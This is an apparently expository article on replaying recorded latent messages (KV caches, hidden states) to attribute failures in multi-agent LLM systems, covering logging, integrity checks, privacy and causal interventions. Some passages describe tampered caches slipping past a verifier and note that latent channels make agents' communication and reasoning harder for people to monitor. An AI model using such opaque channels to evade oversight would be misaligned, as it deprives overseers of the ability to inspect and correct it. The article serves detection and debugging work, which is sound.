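# Replaying recorded activation messages to find which AI agent caused a failure

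## How agents communicate without text, and what a replay does

A multi-agent system built on large language models divides a task among several model instances, called agents, each with its own instructions and often its own documents. In most such systems, the agents write to one another in ordinary language, and developers log the messages. When the system gives a wrong answer, someone can read the log and look for the message where things went wrong. In some research systems, an agent instead sends a latent message, a block of numbers from its internal computation, and the receiving agent computes directly on those numbers. Developers then have no conversation to read when the system fails. One remedy is to record the latent messages, rerun the receiving agents with one message altered, and see whether the failure goes away.

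### What a model holds internally

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of latent communication, defines a hidden state as the output of one complete layer for one token, so a model with 36 layers produces 36 hidden states per token. The model uses the last layer's hidden state for the final token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

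Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the current token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the layer computes a key, which helps determine how much later tokens draw on it, and a value, the content they take from it. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the model stores them at every layer in what is called the KV cache. A second copy of the same model that starts from this cache can continue generating as though it had processed the original text.

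The sender is the agent that produces a latent message, and the receiver is the agent whose computation takes it in. The encoder consists of the sender's weights and code that turn its internal state into the transmitted message. The injection point is where the message enters the receiver's computation.

### Three carriers

The non-text message format closest to text is the probability-weighted embedding, used by a method called CIPHER. *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* (Tang, Su and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Suppose a sender assigns 70% probability to the digit 6 and 30% to the digit 3. In text, it must write one of them. Under CIPHER, it sends 0.7 times the embedding of 6 plus 0.3 times the embedding of 3, so the message reflects both probabilities. The receiver gets a sequence of these blended vectors in place of the usual word embeddings.

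Hidden states carry more, because they reflect the model's processing of its whole context. In Interlat, which Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, the sender writes a plan and the system collects the last-layer hidden state for each token. A small trained module rescales these vectors, and the receiver takes them in between two marker tokens. In Tang and colleagues' hybrid system, the sender transmits its text together with the change in hidden state from each token to the next, and the system adds those changes to the receiver's hidden states at a few selected layers. A text log of such an exchange looks complete because it contains all the words, but it lacks the vectors sent with them.

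The third carrier is the KV cache, which includes keys and values from every layer and is by far the bulkiest. Two copies of one model can exchange caches directly. Different models need an adapter, a learned map that translates the message into the receiver's vector space. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter that strips the sender's position information from the keys, pairs each receiver layer with a sender layer at a similar relative depth, passes the vectors through small trained networks, and adds the receiver's position information. Chen and colleagues train it first to reproduce the cache the receiver would have built from the same text, then to help the receiver generate good answers.

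### LatentMAS, step by step

Much of the later testing concerns LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. It needs no training. In one arrangement, four agents (planner, critic, refiner and solver) work in a chain. In another, agents for mathematics, science and code work separately and a summarizer combines their results.

The first agent processes the question and its role instructions in the usual way, up to the last-layer hidden state $h$ at the final position. An ordinary model would now pick a token. The LatentMAS agent feeds $h$ back in as its next input instead. Last-layer hidden states differ statistically from the embeddings that a model expects as input, so the system first multiplies by an alignment matrix:

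$$e = hW_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger} W_{\text{in}}$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ is the model's input embedding matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix. The system computes $W_a$ once and reuses it. Zou and colleagues found that using $W_a$ raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3% on three tasks. The agent repeats the loop for a fixed number of latent steps. On the tasks where they varied that number, accuracy peaked at around 40 to 80 steps.

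The system then copies the agent's KV cache at every layer, covering both the prompt and the latent steps, and prepends it, layer by layer, to the next agent's cache. That agent can attend to all of it while running its own latent steps, and then passes on the enlarged cache. Only the last agent writes text.

Across nine benchmarks, Zou and colleagues report average accuracy gains over a single model of 14.6% for the chain and 13.3% for the hierarchy. Those figures combine the benefit of having a team with the benefit of the latent channel. Compared with the same teams exchanging text, the gains are 2.8% and 4.6%, and they vary by model and task. Switching from text to the latent channel raised the chain's accuracy from 81.1% to 86.5% on a programming benchmark with the 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, but lowered it from 89.8% to 88.2% on school mathematics with the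 4-billion version. The efficiency gains were larger, with 70.8% and 83.7% fewer output tokens than the text teams and runs about four times as fast.

Zou and colleagues also prove that an agent given its predecessor's cache produces the same output as one given the predecessor's output directly. This establishes that the content arrives, but not that it accounts for the gains. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) point out in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* that a better score is equally consistent with the cache merely perturbing the receiver in a helpful way.

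### Why developers want it, and what the log loses

When agents communicate in text, the sender generates a message one token at a time and the receiver processes the same tokens again. A latent message can avoid much of that work, and it may also carry more information. Liu estimates that a single token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits and could hold alternatives and degrees of confidence that the chosen word leaves out. Raw capacity probably greatly overstates the advantage. Du and colleagues compressed messages to as few as eight vectors and kept competitive performance, with up to 24 times less communication delay, so much of the original must have been redundant for the task.

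Communicating through caches looks more useful when agents hold different evidence. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) gave specialist agents separate documents and had a coordinator answer from their KV caches. On 7,405 questions that require combining documents, a team built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave exactly the right answer 45.0% of the time, compared with 24.4% when the specialists sent text. However, the text messages were short statements, while the caches held everything the specialists had processed, so longer messages might have narrowed the gap.

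Developers give up the transcript. The only readable text in a LatentMAS log is the question, the agents' instructions and the last agent's answer, unless someone turns on a debug mode that converts latent steps into text. In Brito and Baquero's design, each specialist writes a short public statement alongside its cache. A verifier checks the statements, but the coordinator works from the caches. When Brito and Baquero altered a cache and left the statement plausible, the verifier could not detect the change.

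### A running example

In this example, the system has the same roles but no verifier. A retailer asks which of its four warehouses, north, south, east or west, can get an order to a customer by Friday. A planner works out what evidence is needed. Specialist A has the stock lists, specialist B has the carriers' timetables, and specialist C has the closure notices. Each specialist processes its own documents and passes a KV cache to a coordinator, which has not seen any of the documents. The coordinator answers south, but the correct answer is north.

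The log contains the inputs and the word "south". Someone could reread all the documents, find no errors in them, and still not know how each specialist interpreted them or which of the three caches caused the coordinator's mistake.

### The replay procedure

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, give a compact description of the intervention at the centre of a replay. The sender produces a message $M$. An injection map $\psi$ combines it with the receiver's own context $c_R$, and the receiver $R$ computes its output from the result. The experimenter puts a replacement $\widetilde{M}$ in the place of $M$:

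$$y_{\widetilde{M}} = R\left(\psi(c_R, \widetilde{M})\right)$$

The weights, prompt, decoding settings and all later computation stay the same, and no other path between the agents may change. Zhang and Emu built this operation to measure a channel's average contribution over many test questions. To investigate one failure, an engineer would apply it to a single recorded run, in five steps.

1. Record. During the live run, save every latent message as it stands just before the injection point, along with the receiver's prompt and settings. Where several messages meet, save their order too. Baquero and Brito (2026), in *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning*, note that the usual way of joining several agents' caches gives different results in different orders, and that nobody can predict the best order beforehand. The coordinator must get A, B and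 C back in the order it first had them.

2. Rerun intact. Give the coordinator the recorded messages unchanged and check that it says "south" again. If it says something else, a different answer after an edit may owe nothing to the edit. Debugging tools for agents that act through text and code use a similar control: *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes one, ReplayRCA, that compares each changed action with a paired rerun of the original action.

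3. Change one message. The engineer can remove B's message, swap in a well-formed one from another run, or add noise to it, and these edits answer different questions. The place of the change depends on the carrier. Zhang and Emu replace probability-weighted embeddings before they enter the receiver's input, and hidden states before any adapter on the receiver's side. In a KV cache they replace only the entries that came from the sender. Even systems that share a receiver can differ here. In the tests of *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), a system called StateBridge inserts its vectors at a marked position inside the receiver's prompt, while LatentMAS supplies its cache as a prefix.

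4. Rerun the receivers. After a change to B's message, only the coordinator has to run again. A change to the planner's message means rerunning the specialists as well, since their caches depend on it. A LatentMAS chain needs particular care, because each agent passes on an enlarged cache. Deleting the planner's entries from the cache that reaches the solver would leave its influence in the entries that the critic and refiner computed while attending to it.

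5. Compare outcomes. Set the edited rerun against the intact one, then restore B's message and do the same for A and C.

Suppose the coordinator answers "north" without B's message and "south" without A's or C's. That points weakly to B, because a coordinator that was guessing would answer "north" a quarter of the time. If the result holds over repeated reruns and with other replacements, the engineer has learned that this failure depended on B's message, given what the others sent. The cause could still be an out-of-date timetable, an error in B's processing, or a coordinator that mishandled a sound message. If the receiver uses an adapter, the translation could also be at fault, since the message is replaced before the adapter translates it.

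To find the cause of a failure, investigators can also rerun agents that exchange text. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents an open-source tool that resamples one step of an agent's run and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Such a rerun adds to what investigators can learn by reading the text, but they may have little other evidence when the messages are latent.

### How far these systems have left the laboratory

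As of early December 2026, public sources showed no deployed product whose agents exchange latent messages. Liu's survey, whose search ran to 15 July 2026, compares eighteen methods, all of them research work, and Brito and Baquero did not measure production serving. Experiments also remain small. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (November 2026) tests a LatentMAS-style relay between two copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on synthetic data.

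Companies are interested in communication without text, though none of the following examples is a deployment. Alibaba researchers worked on Interlat, and NVIDIA researchers worked on Chen and colleagues' adapter. Ramp Labs, a company research team, used 126 benchmark questions to test sharing memory through the KV cache between an orchestrating agent and its workers. Developers can also download *AVP*, a Python package on PyPI that passes the full cache between copies of one model and falls back to text when two models are incompatible.

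The methods need access to the internal states of both models, which in practice limits them to models with downloadable weights or a developer's own models. Commercial serving software also stores and moves KV caches, but Liu distinguishes this from communication because its purpose is to avoid repeating a computation, and the text behind the cache usually still exists.

The closest example in a leading commercial model involves reasoning within one model rather than communication between agents. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, discusses a press report that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Redwood Research, in *an operationalization of opaque serial depth*, mentions its proposal that AI companies disclose how far their architectures allow latent reasoning and communication.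 Without such disclosure, outsiders cannot rule out that a laboratory already runs agents internally that communicate without text.

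## What has to be recorded, and how much space it takes

To replay the coordinator's answer in the warehouse example, an engineer needs the three caches it received and enough information to put them back into the same computation. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) describes part of such a record. In its simulated auctions, agents pass hidden states privately and then bid in public. For each monitored exchange, the system writes a private row containing the sender's and receiver's hidden states, the latent message, the receiver's score for every possible bid and details of the task. An identifier links the row to the public bid that followed.

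### The fields of a record

Replaying a failure weeks later, possibly on another machine, takes more than that row contains.

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Message tensor (the block of numbers) and its shape | The engineer must recompute the message and may get a different one |
| Number format | Software may read the stored bytes as the wrong numbers |
| Layer, position and time of injection | The message enters the receiver's computation in the wrong place |
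| Sender and receiver identity | Nobody can tell whose message to remove |
| Hashes of the encoder, adapter and model weights | The rerun may use a different version without anyone noticing |
| Receiver's context, including the order of messages | The answer may change for reasons unrelated to the edit |
| Decoding settings | The receiver may choose its words by a different rule |
| Position in the random-number stream | A receiver that samples at random draws different numbers |
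| Event identifier | The engineer may match the message to the wrong public action |

Some of these omissions would stop a replay with an error, while others would let it run and give a misleading answer. Li, An and Du (2026), in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, ran the Qwen3-4B model in bfloat16, while Brito and Baquero ran it in float16. Both number formats use two bytes per number but divide the bits differently, so the two bytes that represent 1.0 in bfloat16 represent 1.875 in float16. If the recording omits the number format, a program that assumes the wrong one can load an entire cache without an error and give the receiver the wrong numbers.

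The record must also include separate position counts for each question and a mask that marks padding. Systems often process several questions together and pad the shorter ones to a common length. Li and colleagues had to count positions separately for each question and pass along the mask, because later agents could otherwise attend to the padding.

The timing of a message can matter too. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) used models that write by repeatedly revising a partly blank text, and let agents exchange vectors at up to four points during the revision. A record of that system has to include the point at which each message arrived. It should also store each sender's message separately, because the receiver takes in the average of all incoming messages, and nobody could remove one sender's message from a stored average.

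The event identifier links each message to the action that followed it. Without it, an engineer would have to match them by time, and when a coordinator handles several orders per second, the caches from one order could be attached to the answer for another. Kaur and colleagues avoid this by matching each row to exactly one exchange between one sender and one receiver, and to the one bid that followed.

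### Identifying the versions

A latent message is usable only with the right models, and its dimensions don't identify them. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have different weights but produce caches with identical dimensions, so a replay tool that checked only dimensions would load one model's cache into the other. Liu says versioning is harder with latent channels than with text.

The usual safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes. The record should contain hashes of the sender's weights, the receiver's weights and any adapter. Adapters need their own hashes because developers can build several between the same two models. Kaur and colleagues fitted three types to the same harmless messages: a flexible linear map, a map limited mainly to rotation and reflection, and a small neural network. Given the same sender state, the three can produce different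 inputs for the receiver.

Developers also need to record which code the encoder ran, because hashes of the weights would be the same even if the code differed. Li and colleagues compress caches with a calculation that can be done exactly or by a faster approximation. The results agree to about one part in 10,000, yet for one variant of the method, accuracy on a 164-problem programming benchmark was 4.3 percentage points lower with the faster code. Li and colleagues note that such a small numerical difference can change which token a model samples.

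A hash identifies a version, but the version can't be recovered from it, so developers also have to keep the weights and code. Qwen3-4B has about four billion parameters, which take about 8 GB at two bytes each. One copy is enough for all runs made with that version.

### How large a message is

Within each layer, attention consists of several units called heads that work in parallel. In many models, groups of heads share one set of keys and values, so there are fewer key-value heads than heads overall. For each token, the cache stores one key and one value per key-value head per layer:

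$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times L \times H_{KV} \times d \times b$$

The 2 counts the key and the value, $L$ is the number of layers, $H_{KV}$ is the number of key-value heads, $d$ is how many numbers each key or value contains, and $b$ is the number of bytes per number. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 layers and eight key-value heads for Qwen3-4B. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), which compares cache dimensions across models, gives 128 numbers per key and per value. With 16-bit numbers, the result is

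$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 147 KB for a token whose text takes roughly four bytes.

Brito and Baquero's measurements fit the formula. On HiddenBench, a set of 65 questions that splits the evidence among agents, their specialists together sent an average of 279 MB of cache per question, or about 1,900 tokens. With an average of 3.9 specialists, that is nearly 490 tokens each, a plausible length for instructions plus evidence. The average was also 279 MB with Qwen3-8B, as the formula predicts, because Qwen3-8B has wider hidden states than the smaller model but the same cache dimensions. On HotPotQA, the larger question set, the average was 134 MB, or about 900 tokens.

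Other designs need a different calculation. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, keys contain 192 numbers and values 128, so they have to be counted separately. The dimensions in *Positions Are Not Facts* give a total of about 276 KB per token. Some newer models use full attention in only a fraction of their layers. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as repeating three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer, so only a quarter of the layers add keys and values for each token. The DeltaNet layers keep a fixed-size running summary instead, which the record must also include. This design saves space but makes replay harder, because the summary blends all the tokens so far and has no separate entries for an engineer to delete.

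Other carriers take much less space. A hidden state in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers, so a system that sends only the last layer's states needs 5,120 bytes per token. Gazzaev and colleagues send four vectors of 128 numbers, 1,024 bytes in total, however long the sender's context is. The estimates below assume four senders and 1,900 tokens per run, and one message per sender in the four-vector case.

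| Stored material | Unit size | One run | A million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KV cache | 147,456 bytes per token | 280 MB | 280 TB |
| Last-layer hidden states | 5,120 bytes per token | 9.7 MB | 9.7 TB |
| Four-vector messages | 1,024 bytes per message | 4 KB | 4 GB |
| Plain text | About 4 bytes per token | 8 KB | 8 GB |

A million full-cache runs would fill fourteen 20-terabyte drives, not counting backups. Writing speed could be a tighter limit. If all the runs took place in one day, the system would have to save more than 3 GB every second. Developers can't log a smaller carrier than the one the agents used, because an exact replay has to give the receiver what it originally received.

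### Ways to save space

The cache in a LatentMAS chain grows at each handoff, so saving all of it every time would store the planner's entries three times and the critic's twice. The system can instead save each agent's additions once and reassemble the caches for replay, with no loss of accuracy. If the three senders contribute equal amounts, this halves the space needed.

Keeping a random sample of runs also leaves each saved record exact, but most failures will have no record. If one run in 10,000 fails, a million runs will contain about 100 failures, and a 1% sample will include about one of them. Developers could instead save everything for a limited time and then delete the records of runs that turned out well. This works only if someone notices the failure before the deletion, and the retailer might not learn about the wrong warehouse until Friday.

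Kaur and colleagues limit the amount of data they store by recording only scheduled exchanges. In auctions with 100 bidders, that meant at most 20 exchanges, although 9,900 ordered pairs of bidders could have communicated. They recorded every scheduled exchange and did not test what happens when a system keeps only some of them.

Another option is to compress the messages with a method that Li and colleagues developed for transmission rather than logging. Before each handoff, the method ranks the tokens in the sender's prompt by how much attention they received during the sender's latent steps. It keeps the cache entries for the top 32 tokens and all the entries from the latent steps. An optional correction estimates the information in the discarded values that the remaining values can't represent, and adds it to them. Across nine benchmarks, the method kept 9.9% to 20.2% of the prompt's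 cache. On the five benchmarks where Li and colleagues measured the complete message, the method made it about 4.7 times smaller.

If the live system sends the compressed cache, saving that cache permits exact replay. If the live system sends the full cache but the log keeps a compressed copy, the replayed receiver gets an input it never had in the original run. With Qwen3-4B, one compressed version with the correction scored 87.5% on school mathematics and 34.0% on graduate-level science, while the full cache scored 89.0% and 39.3%. Even where the averages match, the two versions may get different questions wrong, so replaying the compressed copy may not reproduce the failure an engineer is investigating.

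Storing numbers less precisely raises the same problem. Li and colleagues made messages 1.9 times smaller with 8-bit numbers and 3.7 times smaller with 4-bit numbers. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 0.9 and 1.5 points, but the 4-bit version lost 6.7 points on one programming benchmark. A log with reduced precision can't support exact replay of a 16-bit message. It might still support distributional replay if repeated intact reruns give the original spread of outcomes.

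Storing the inputs as text and recomputing the caches when needed saves the most space, taking about 8 KB per run instead of 280 MB. Recomputing is also quick. Brito and Baquero estimated 2.4 seconds for a complete latent run with specialists working in parallel. Their specialist-removal experiment also recomputed caches instead of deleting entries from a stored one. However, a recomputed message will match the original bit for bit only if the weights, code and arithmetic are the same. If the sender sampled any tokens, the random numbers must match too. This doesn't apply to LatentMAS agents before the last one, because they don't sample tokens.

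Recomputation can also remove the fault under investigation. Suppose an error in transit corrupted specialist B's cache. The recomputed cache would be sound, the coordinator would answer "north" in the replay, and the engineer would not know why the live answer was different. Saving a 32-byte hash of each original message would reveal the discrepancy and take up almost no space. If the hashes match, the recomputed message is exact, but a mismatch could come from either harmless rounding or serious corruption. A reasonable compromise might be to keep text and hashes for every run, and full caches for recent runs.

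### Checking that a record is intact

A plain hash can detect accidental damage, but anyone who can replace a stored message could replace its hash too. Brito and Baquero guard against deliberate changes with a keyed check called an HMAC. The system creates a manifest containing a hash of the message's bytes, the specialist's identity, the session, the model, a hash of the specialist's public statement and a description of the tensor. It then computes a tag from the manifest and a secret key. Before the coordinator uses the message, the system repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid tag for an altered manifest.

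The check accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected all 295 altered ones. These counts mainly confirm that the software works, since changing any bit of a message almost certainly changes its hash. The trials relied on recorded identities and descriptions of the caches because even this team, which was studying cache integrity, had not saved the full contents in its earlier runs. Separate tests on actual tensors confirmed that the check rejects a message after a change to a single value.

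A live system also needs a rule for messages that fail the check. Brito and Baquero compared two rules by treating one specialist's message per question as having failed. On HiddenBench, dropping that message gave 33.8% exact answers, about the same as the full team, while replacing it with the specialist's public statement gave 18.5%. On 100 HotPotQA questions, dropping the message gave 45% and replacing it gave 46%.

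A valid tag shows that a message hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, but it is no evidence that the content was right. If specialist B misread the timetable, or if someone had taken control of B, the system would still sign the misleading cache and the check would accept it. The engineer could be confident that the replay used what B sent, but would still need to run it to find out whether B's message mattered.

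*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) puts the check inside the message by adding a faint watermark to the keys and values. A secret key determines which 16 of the 128 numbers in each key or value to change, and whether to raise or lower each one. To verify a cache, the system multiplies the received numbers by the expected signs and averages them. The resulting score averaged 0.31 with the right key and is close to zero with a wrong one, because the raised and lowered numbers then cancel out. With a threshold of 0.01, the system recognised all 1,500 marked handoffs and accepted none with a wrong key.

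Each agent has its own key, which helps locate the handoff where a chain went wrong. Since later agents leave earlier entries unchanged, the planner's mark should still be present when the cache reaches the last agent. In a normal chain, it was present in all 500 runs. When the critic replaced its input with its own content, the planner's mark passed the check in only 3 of 500 runs. If the critic marked the substitute, the critic's mark appeared in all 500 runs, identifying the critic as the source. Scores for individual layers can locate a change more precisely. When Beheshti and Xu altered the values in 17 of the model's 36 layers, the average scores fell in exactly those 17.

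This evidence is weaker for a single incident. The altered caches still scored between about 0.04 and 0.31, so the published rule, which accepts any score above 0.01, would have accepted them. Beheshti and Xu identified the affected layers by comparing scores before and after the change across 500 examples, and in one layer the average fall was only 0.014. To make a similar comparison, an engineer with one suspicious cache would need to know what its scores should have been.

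With the watermark, the log has to contain the marked cache, because the receiver computes on that version. Dropping entries to compress the cache disrupts the pattern and causes false alarms. Marking a 14-token message took 0.22 seconds, and the time grows in proportion to length, so a 490-token message like those of Brito and Baquero's specialists would take about 8 seconds. Beheshti and Xu expect better code to reduce this substantially. Like a signature, the watermark can't expose an agent that reads its input, marks its cache correctly and still sends something misleading.

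Both checks can interfere with replay. The manifest ties a message to its session, and KVMARK can optionally tie its mark to the question. With that option, only 1 of 500 caches reused for a different question passed. The checks will therefore probably reject a message that an engineer swaps in from another run. The replay software needs to verify the original record first, then either disable the check for the edited rerun or sign the edited message with a separate test key.

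### Privacy of stored messages

A log of caches may expose private information even though nobody can read it directly. Gazzaev and colleagues warn that dense vectors may still encode such information. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much someone could recover, and it names logging systems as one place where private information could leak. In a test with four Qwen3-4B agents sharing caches as in LatentMAS, attempts to reconstruct private inputs succeeded 87.1% of the time.

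Controlling what the agents write barely helped, leaving the success rate at 84.5%. Adding random noise to the messages reduced it to 33.2%, but also lowered the team's helpfulness score from 0.78 to 0.29. LCGuard instead transforms each cache before transmission. Its training alternates between improving a decoder that reconstructs the private inputs and adjusting the transformation to prevent that reconstruction while preserving task performance. LCGuard reduced the success rate to 21.6%, with a helpfulness score of 0.71. Task accuracy was 71%, compared with 72% for unprotected caches.

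Those figures depend on the decoder, and a better decoder might later recover more from the same log. A central log also exposes all of a run's messages at once. When Asif and colleagues trained the transformation to protect each link separately, the success rate was 25.9% instead of 21.6%, which suggests private information can accumulate across messages.

The transformation affects replay in the same way as compression. If the live system applies it, the transformed cache is the message, and the transformation becomes part of the encoder, with its own hash. If developers apply it only to the log, they can no longer replay the run exactly. Either way, the log needs at least the same access controls and deletion dates as the original documents. Developers can store the inputs and recompute the caches instead of keeping them, but this puts the private documents into the log as ordinary text.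 They can find and delete a customer's name in that text, though deleting it changes the recomputed cache.

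## What removing, swapping and noising a message can prove

With a complete record, an engineer can rerun the coordinator with specialist B's message changed. If the answer changes too, the coordinator may have lost misleading information, gained better information, or received numbers it couldn't process. To tell these apart, the engineer has to choose carefully what to replace the message with.

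### The causal model

The replay equation, $y = R(\psi(c_R, M))$, is also a causal model of how the receiver's output $y$ depends on its context $c_R and the message $M$. An intervention, written $do(M := \widetilde{M})$, sets the message to a chosen value $\widetilde{M}$ regardless of what the sender produced. If everything else stays the same, including any random numbers, any change in $y$ must come from the change in the message.

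Observation alone can't establish this. B's caches might look unusual in most failed runs only because difficult orders produce both unusual caches and wrong answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that in general, someone who labels an agent's failure by reading the finished transcript can't distinguish its cause from something that merely accompanied it. They propose restoring the agent to the same point, changing only the suspected part of its history, and running it again.

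An engineer who swaps B's message should keep its place in the order and the label that identifies B as the sender, because the label may affect how the receiver treats the message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment with text in which models saw identical wrong claims, presented either as their own reasoning or as coming from a user, tool or memory. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims were attributed to one of those other sources.

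### What to put in the message's place

Ablation removes the message or sets it to zero. Swapping replaces it with a well-formed message from another example, run or agent. Noising adds random values to it or replaces it with random values that have the same statistics.

| Replacement for B's message | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or zeros | Does the presence of a message matter? |
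| B's message about another order | Does it matter that the message concerns this order? |
| B's message from a similar run that went well | Would a sound message have prevented the failure? |
| A message the coordinator generates itself | Did the coordinator need a separate agent? |
| The true message with a little noise | How sensitive is the answer to the exact numbers? |
| Random numbers with matched statistics | Does this input reach the receiver's computation at all? |

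Researchers choose replacement messages so that as little as possible changes apart from the content. Zhang and Emu use messages of about the same length from the same test set. Cheng and colleagues shuffle the caches within a batch so that every question gets another question's cache. The receivers then get the same set of caches, and only the pairing differs. Gazzaev and colleagues also vary when the message is delivered, since the right message may be useless if it arrives too late.

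### Separating presence from content

Let $U_{\text{true}}$ be the receiver's accuracy with the true messages, $U_{\text{swap}}$ its accuracy with messages from other examples, and $U_0$ its accuracy with no message. The presence effect is $U_{\text{true}} - U_0$ and the content effect is $U_{\text{true}} - U_{\text{swap}}$. The remaining difference, $U_{\text{swap}} - U_0$, is the generic effect of receiving some well-formed message, whatever it is about. Adding and subtracting $U_{\text{swap}}$ gives

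$$\underbrace{U_{\text{true}} - U_0}_{\text{presence}} = \underbrace{(U_{\text{swap}} - U_0)}_{\text{generic}} + \underbrace{(U_{\text{true}} - U_{\text{swap}})}_{\text{content}}$$

Suppose the coordinator handles 100 orders. It gets 60 right without B's messages, 48 right with B's messages about other orders, and 60 right with B's messages about the correct orders. The presence effect is zero, the sum of a generic effect of −12 points and a content effect of +12. The coordinator uses the content of B's messages, but the benefit cancels out the disruption of processing an extra message. Someone who compared only the runs with and without B would wrongly conclude that the coordinator ignores B's messages. Zhang and Emu measured such a near-cancellation in LatentMAS.

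The 12-point content effect can be divided further. Suppose the coordinator generates the messages itself, using the same amount of computation, and gets 57 orders right. It could then supply 9 of the 12 points on its own, and the other 3 would depend on having a separate agent.

As Cheng and colleagues point out, such identities hold algebraically, whether or not the model handles the two parts separately. How to interpret them depends on which messages are swapped in. If a message about another order leads the coordinator to that order's warehouse, $U_{\text{swap}}$ will be too low, and both the generic harm and the benefit of the content will look larger than they are. Cheng and colleagues found that receivers often did answer from the other example's facts, so they included a second control, in which the sender processes the same question with irrelevant facts in the same format. For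 B, those facts could be a timetable for a region with none of the four warehouses.

### Where the method comes from

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrows the underlying idea from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Mediation analysis separates the two effects. The paper treats parts of a language model as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. In one example, a model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time. When "man" replaced "nurse", the figures became 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of the change passed through one component, researchers can keep "nurse" in the input and give that component the value it has for "man". In a replay, the latent message corresponds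 to that component.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a similar method, now called activation patching, to find where a model processes facts. They added noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject, then restored the original hidden states at particular layers and tokens to see which brought back the right answer. Without noise, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. With noise, restoring the most influential hidden state at the subject's last token brought the average to 19.5%.

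*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "positive signaling", where messages are statistically related to what the sender observes or does, from "positive listening", where messages change the receiver's behaviour. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play simple games in which each could send a symbol before acting. The symbols predicted the senders' own actions, with a score of 0.202 in the smallest games. The score was still 0.198 when every symbol was replaced with a random one before the other agent saw it, so the symbols' usefulness couldn't have caused the relationship. It arose because the same network layers produced both the action and the symbol, and it nearly disappeared when separate networks produced them. Similarly, finding the word "south" encoded in B's cache would not show that the coordinator used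 it.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used interventions to measure how much one agent listens to another. They considered alternative messages that an agent could have sent and calculated how far the actual message shifted the other agent's probabilities for its next action. An engineer can similarly measure how far a message shifts the coordinator's scores for the four warehouses, which may change even when its answer stays the same.

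### Why zeros and noise can mislead

A receiver still attends to a cache that has been set to zero. A model gives each cache entry a share of attention proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is a score for how well the entry's key matches the current token. A key of all zeros has a score of 0, and $e^0$ is 1, so the entry still gets a share of attention but contributes nothing. Suppose B's 490 entries are all zero and 100 other entries each have a score of 2. The zeroed entries then take about 40% of the attention, which weakens the contribution of the other 100. Deleting the entries avoids this but may leave the receiver with a shorter context than usual.

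Lowe and colleagues warn that setting messages to zero may make a network fail even if the messages contained nothing useful, because networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. Random noise causes a similar problem because, even when it matches the average and spread of a real message, it doesn't preserve the relationships among the numbers.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared swapping a word with adding noise to it. They gave a small model sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name into the answer, and on normal sentences they gave the correct name an average of 58% of their attention. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" made "John" the answer, and these heads switched to it as usual. When noise was added to the second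 "John" instead, the heads split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the signals that guide these heads fully repaired the output after the swap, but only about half repaired it after the noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever possible because noise can give parts of the model unfamiliar inputs, and they have the same concern about ablation.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares four replacements for a model's internal values: zeros, an average, noise and values from another input. It similarly favours the last as probably the most principled, because the model really produces such values. Trying B's messages from 50 orders separately and averaging the outcomes would be better than averaging the messages themselves, since an averaged message might not resemble any that B ever sends.

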